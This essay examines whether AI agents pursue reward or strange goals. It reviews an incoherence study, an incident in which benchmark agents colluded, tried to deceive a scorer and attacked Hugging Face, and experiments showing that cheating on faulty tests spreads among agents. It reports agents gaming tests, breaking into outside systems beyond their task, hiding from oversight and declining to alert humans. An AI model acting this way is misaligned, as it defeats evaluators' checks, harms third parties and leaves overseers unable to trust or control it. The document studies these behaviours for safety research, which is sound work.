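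The question post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

The dispute affects how we should interpret reward hacking. Suppose an AI writes code that passes a faulty test but doesn't work. The AI might want the reward for passing, or training might have left it with a habit of writing whatever passes, without considering reward. We could better distinguish these explanations by offering it a choice between a high score with no working program and a working program with no score. Even if the AI writes "this will get more reward" in its reasoning, it may mean only that its approach will do the job well.

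Unlike Turner's robot, language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen an interest in reward that is already there.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

An AI that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a confused one should go wrong in many. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to measure how far AI mistakes look like the work of an optimiser. They divided average error into two parts:

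error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between an AI's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. An AI that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of which comes from bias. An AI that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is 10.

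Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first AI scores 0 and the second scores 1. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

Researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models' mistakes were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

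Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. We would not expect this from a model with a stable goal of staying switched on.

The effect of size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their mistakes on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned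 to follow the path to it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs' failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also point out that a language model has to be trained to act as an optimiser, and that this may be no easier than training it to do what people intend.

These results count against the idea that greater intelligence automatically makes an AI single-minded. They are weaker evidence that capable AIs won't be dangerous optimisers, because incoherence measures only the proportion of error that comes from variance. For example, if an old model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 9, and a new one has 1 and 4, incoherence rises from 50% to 80% but total error falls from 18 to 5. The new model hits its target more reliably, so it would be more dangerous if the target were harmful.

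The study, which found mostly confusion in long tasks, also wasn't designed to detect strange final goals. The researchers chose tasks with known right answers and objectives they believe were well specified. A model that secretly wanted titanium cubes could answer every chemistry question correctly. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error will come to dominate as models improve if developers train them on a badly specified objective.

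Averaging can remove some of that confusion. When o4-mini's answers were averaged in groups, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group and bias stayed the same. An agent often can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo the first one before trying again. But a group of agents can check one another's work before anyone acts on it.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

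In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises investigating. METR published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

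The agents were trying to pass their test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to understand and deceive this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding clues about it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flag.

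METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
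| An order from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nothing in the table resembles the goal of making paperclips. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but if they are roughly right, the attack is a clear case of pursuing an ordinary goal by harmful means.

Two-thirds of these agents sought infrastructure or credentials, the kinds of resources that Bostrom and Omohundro expected AIs to seek. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, distinguishes between instrumental goals that follow from the structure of the task and behaviour that looks similar but arises by accident from training, infrastructure and circumstances. The attack seems to have involved both. Credentials would help with many tasks, but these agents might never have looked for Hugging Face's credentials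 if their own tasks had been possible and they had not discovered one another.

Some agents weighed their options much as expected utility theory recommends. One considered an experiment that might reveal more about the scorer. It estimated the chance of any benefit at below 5% and the risk to its own task at perhaps over 20%, and decided against the experiment.

Other agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn from the result. Many of them had little time left, or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another wrote that it was instinctively against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise after a third agent argued that the information could save hundreds.

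This behaviour seems to fit Bostrom's account, on which survival is valuable only as a means, better than it fits a basic urge to survive, since an agent that can no longer pass has little to gain by continuing. But a purely selfish agent would have had no reason to volunteer. METR found many agents sharing discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and didn't notice agents leaving the common work to others. Perhaps the agents cared a little about one another's success, or had learned to behave like members of a team and did so as soon as they found one.

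The group was surprisingly well organised. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often delegated part of the work. The agents also reproduced one another's results and agreed on signals for stopping an action. METR believes that together they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even over a long run. But they also duplicated work, got into conflicts and made confident predictions that soon failed. So the group corrected some of its members' mistakes, but its behaviour was still partly incoherent.

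Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but they hoped to find something interesting and share it. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours, more than 90% joined in. One admitted that the attack was outside its assignment, but justified continuing partly by calculation and partly by imitation: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

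The agents also had scruples, but applied them inconsistently. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but checked with the other agents first. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, even though both were using a computer that agents had broken into. Carlsmith suggested that an AI with imperfect inhibitions might find a harmful plan that its scruples did not rule out, and something like that happened here. Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

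There are good reasons for caution about these findings. METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part, to read the transcripts. METR couldn't run experiments on the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. Under its agreement with OpenAI, it also didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Readers criticised these limits in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One also blamed the benchmark, because an agent given an impossible task can succeed only by cheating.

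Shortly before this investigation began, METR urged AI companies to look into the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until someone does that for this attack, nobody can say whether the agents cared about passing for its own sake, about reward, or about following their instructions as they understood them.

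Agents had a similar motive in a less dramatic incident. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes researchers who found 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to look things up on the internet without writing anything there, but they used a public wiki to ask one another for answers and pool their results, mainly to succeed at the task.

### Cheating that spreads

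If agents cheat because their peers do, their behaviour may depend less on a fixed goal than on what they have just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests for its code was faulty, and the agent could pass it only by breaking a rule in its instructions. An agent that followed the rule could either fail the test or report the fault.

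When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A single example was often enough. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

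| Model | No cheats shown | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This could still be consistent with a fixed goal of passing at any cost, even though the model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in every column and cheating was always possible. An agent with a fixed goal may act differently when it learns something new. If it wants the system to accept its work, it has more reason to cheat once it knows that the system accepts cheats.

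Some of the results support this explanation. Of 68 lone agents told in a single sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

But 68% is still a large share of agents copying a method they know has failed. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. An agent that cared only about acceptance should have looked for another method.

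Vaid suggests that the record may act as permission by showing what the group tolerates, or may supply a method, since every honest solution failed the faulty test and the cheat was the only working code agents could see. The agents often mentioned permission in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision. Vaid also checked whether an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, internally represented cheating as permitted. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having explicit permission, agents who saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and agents who saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is only weak evidence that the label made cheating seem more permitted.

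Seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat later, but most of this effect disappeared with the conversation, so cheating had not become a lasting goal of the model. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat then got a new problem and an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

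The same was true of larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Good influences also spread. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheater, but only 12 did when an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

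Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The result shows that models differ in how much context influences them, and training may be part of the reason. It isn't enough to conclude that Anthropic has solved the problem, because in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

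The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how Google DeepMind researchers saw cheating spread among AI agents without having planted it. They told 100 agents working on mathematical proofs not to cheat, but one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so other agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs. Within half an hour, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

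All the agents ran on the same model but behaved differently. According to the technology site tbreak, the researchers classed 9% as exploiters, 5% as converts, 24% as whistleblowers and 62% as unaware of the cheating. A goal built into the model can't by itself explain why one copy cheated and another reported the cheating. Chance and what each agent saw must have caused much of the variation.

The cheating in both studies therefore seems to come from an ordinary goal, passing the test, combined with a great deal of imitation. This is less alarming than a hidden plan, but testing a model alone might not reveal it. A developer might find that a single copy hardly ever cheats, then run a thousand copies that learn to cheat from one another. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that safety in individual agents often doesn't carry over to groups, and that many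 copies of a model might go wrong in the same way at once.

### From present systems to superintelligence

None of these studies found an AI with a strange final goal. But an AI that wanted only titanium cubes would also try to pass its tests if it were preparing for a treacherous turn. To distinguish it from an AI without a strange goal, researchers would need to see a model pursue the same peculiar result in unrelated settings, even when this lowered its score. The experiments on cheating weren't designed to look for that, and METR could only read existing records.

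The agents' tasks also lasted only hours or days, and none of the agents could have expected a takeover to succeed, so we can't tell from their behaviour what they would do if they had a real chance. Researchers can try to convince an AI in a sandbox that its chance is higher, but it may not believe them.

Trends in these models may also not hold for a superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as tasks grew longer, but companies want agents that can work for weeks without losing track, and they will train for it. If they succeed, their AIs will be more consistent than today's. Those AIs might be consistently honest or consistently intent on high scores, and we can't predict which from how scattered a 2025 model's mistakes were.

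Imitation may also matter less in a very capable AI. Many of Vaid's agents seem to have copied a cheat because it was the only working solution they could see. A superintelligence could invent its own cheats, so the absence of a bad example would protect people less. But it would also be better at recognising that a test was faulty and telling someone, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. Whether it chose to would depend on what it had learned to care about in training.
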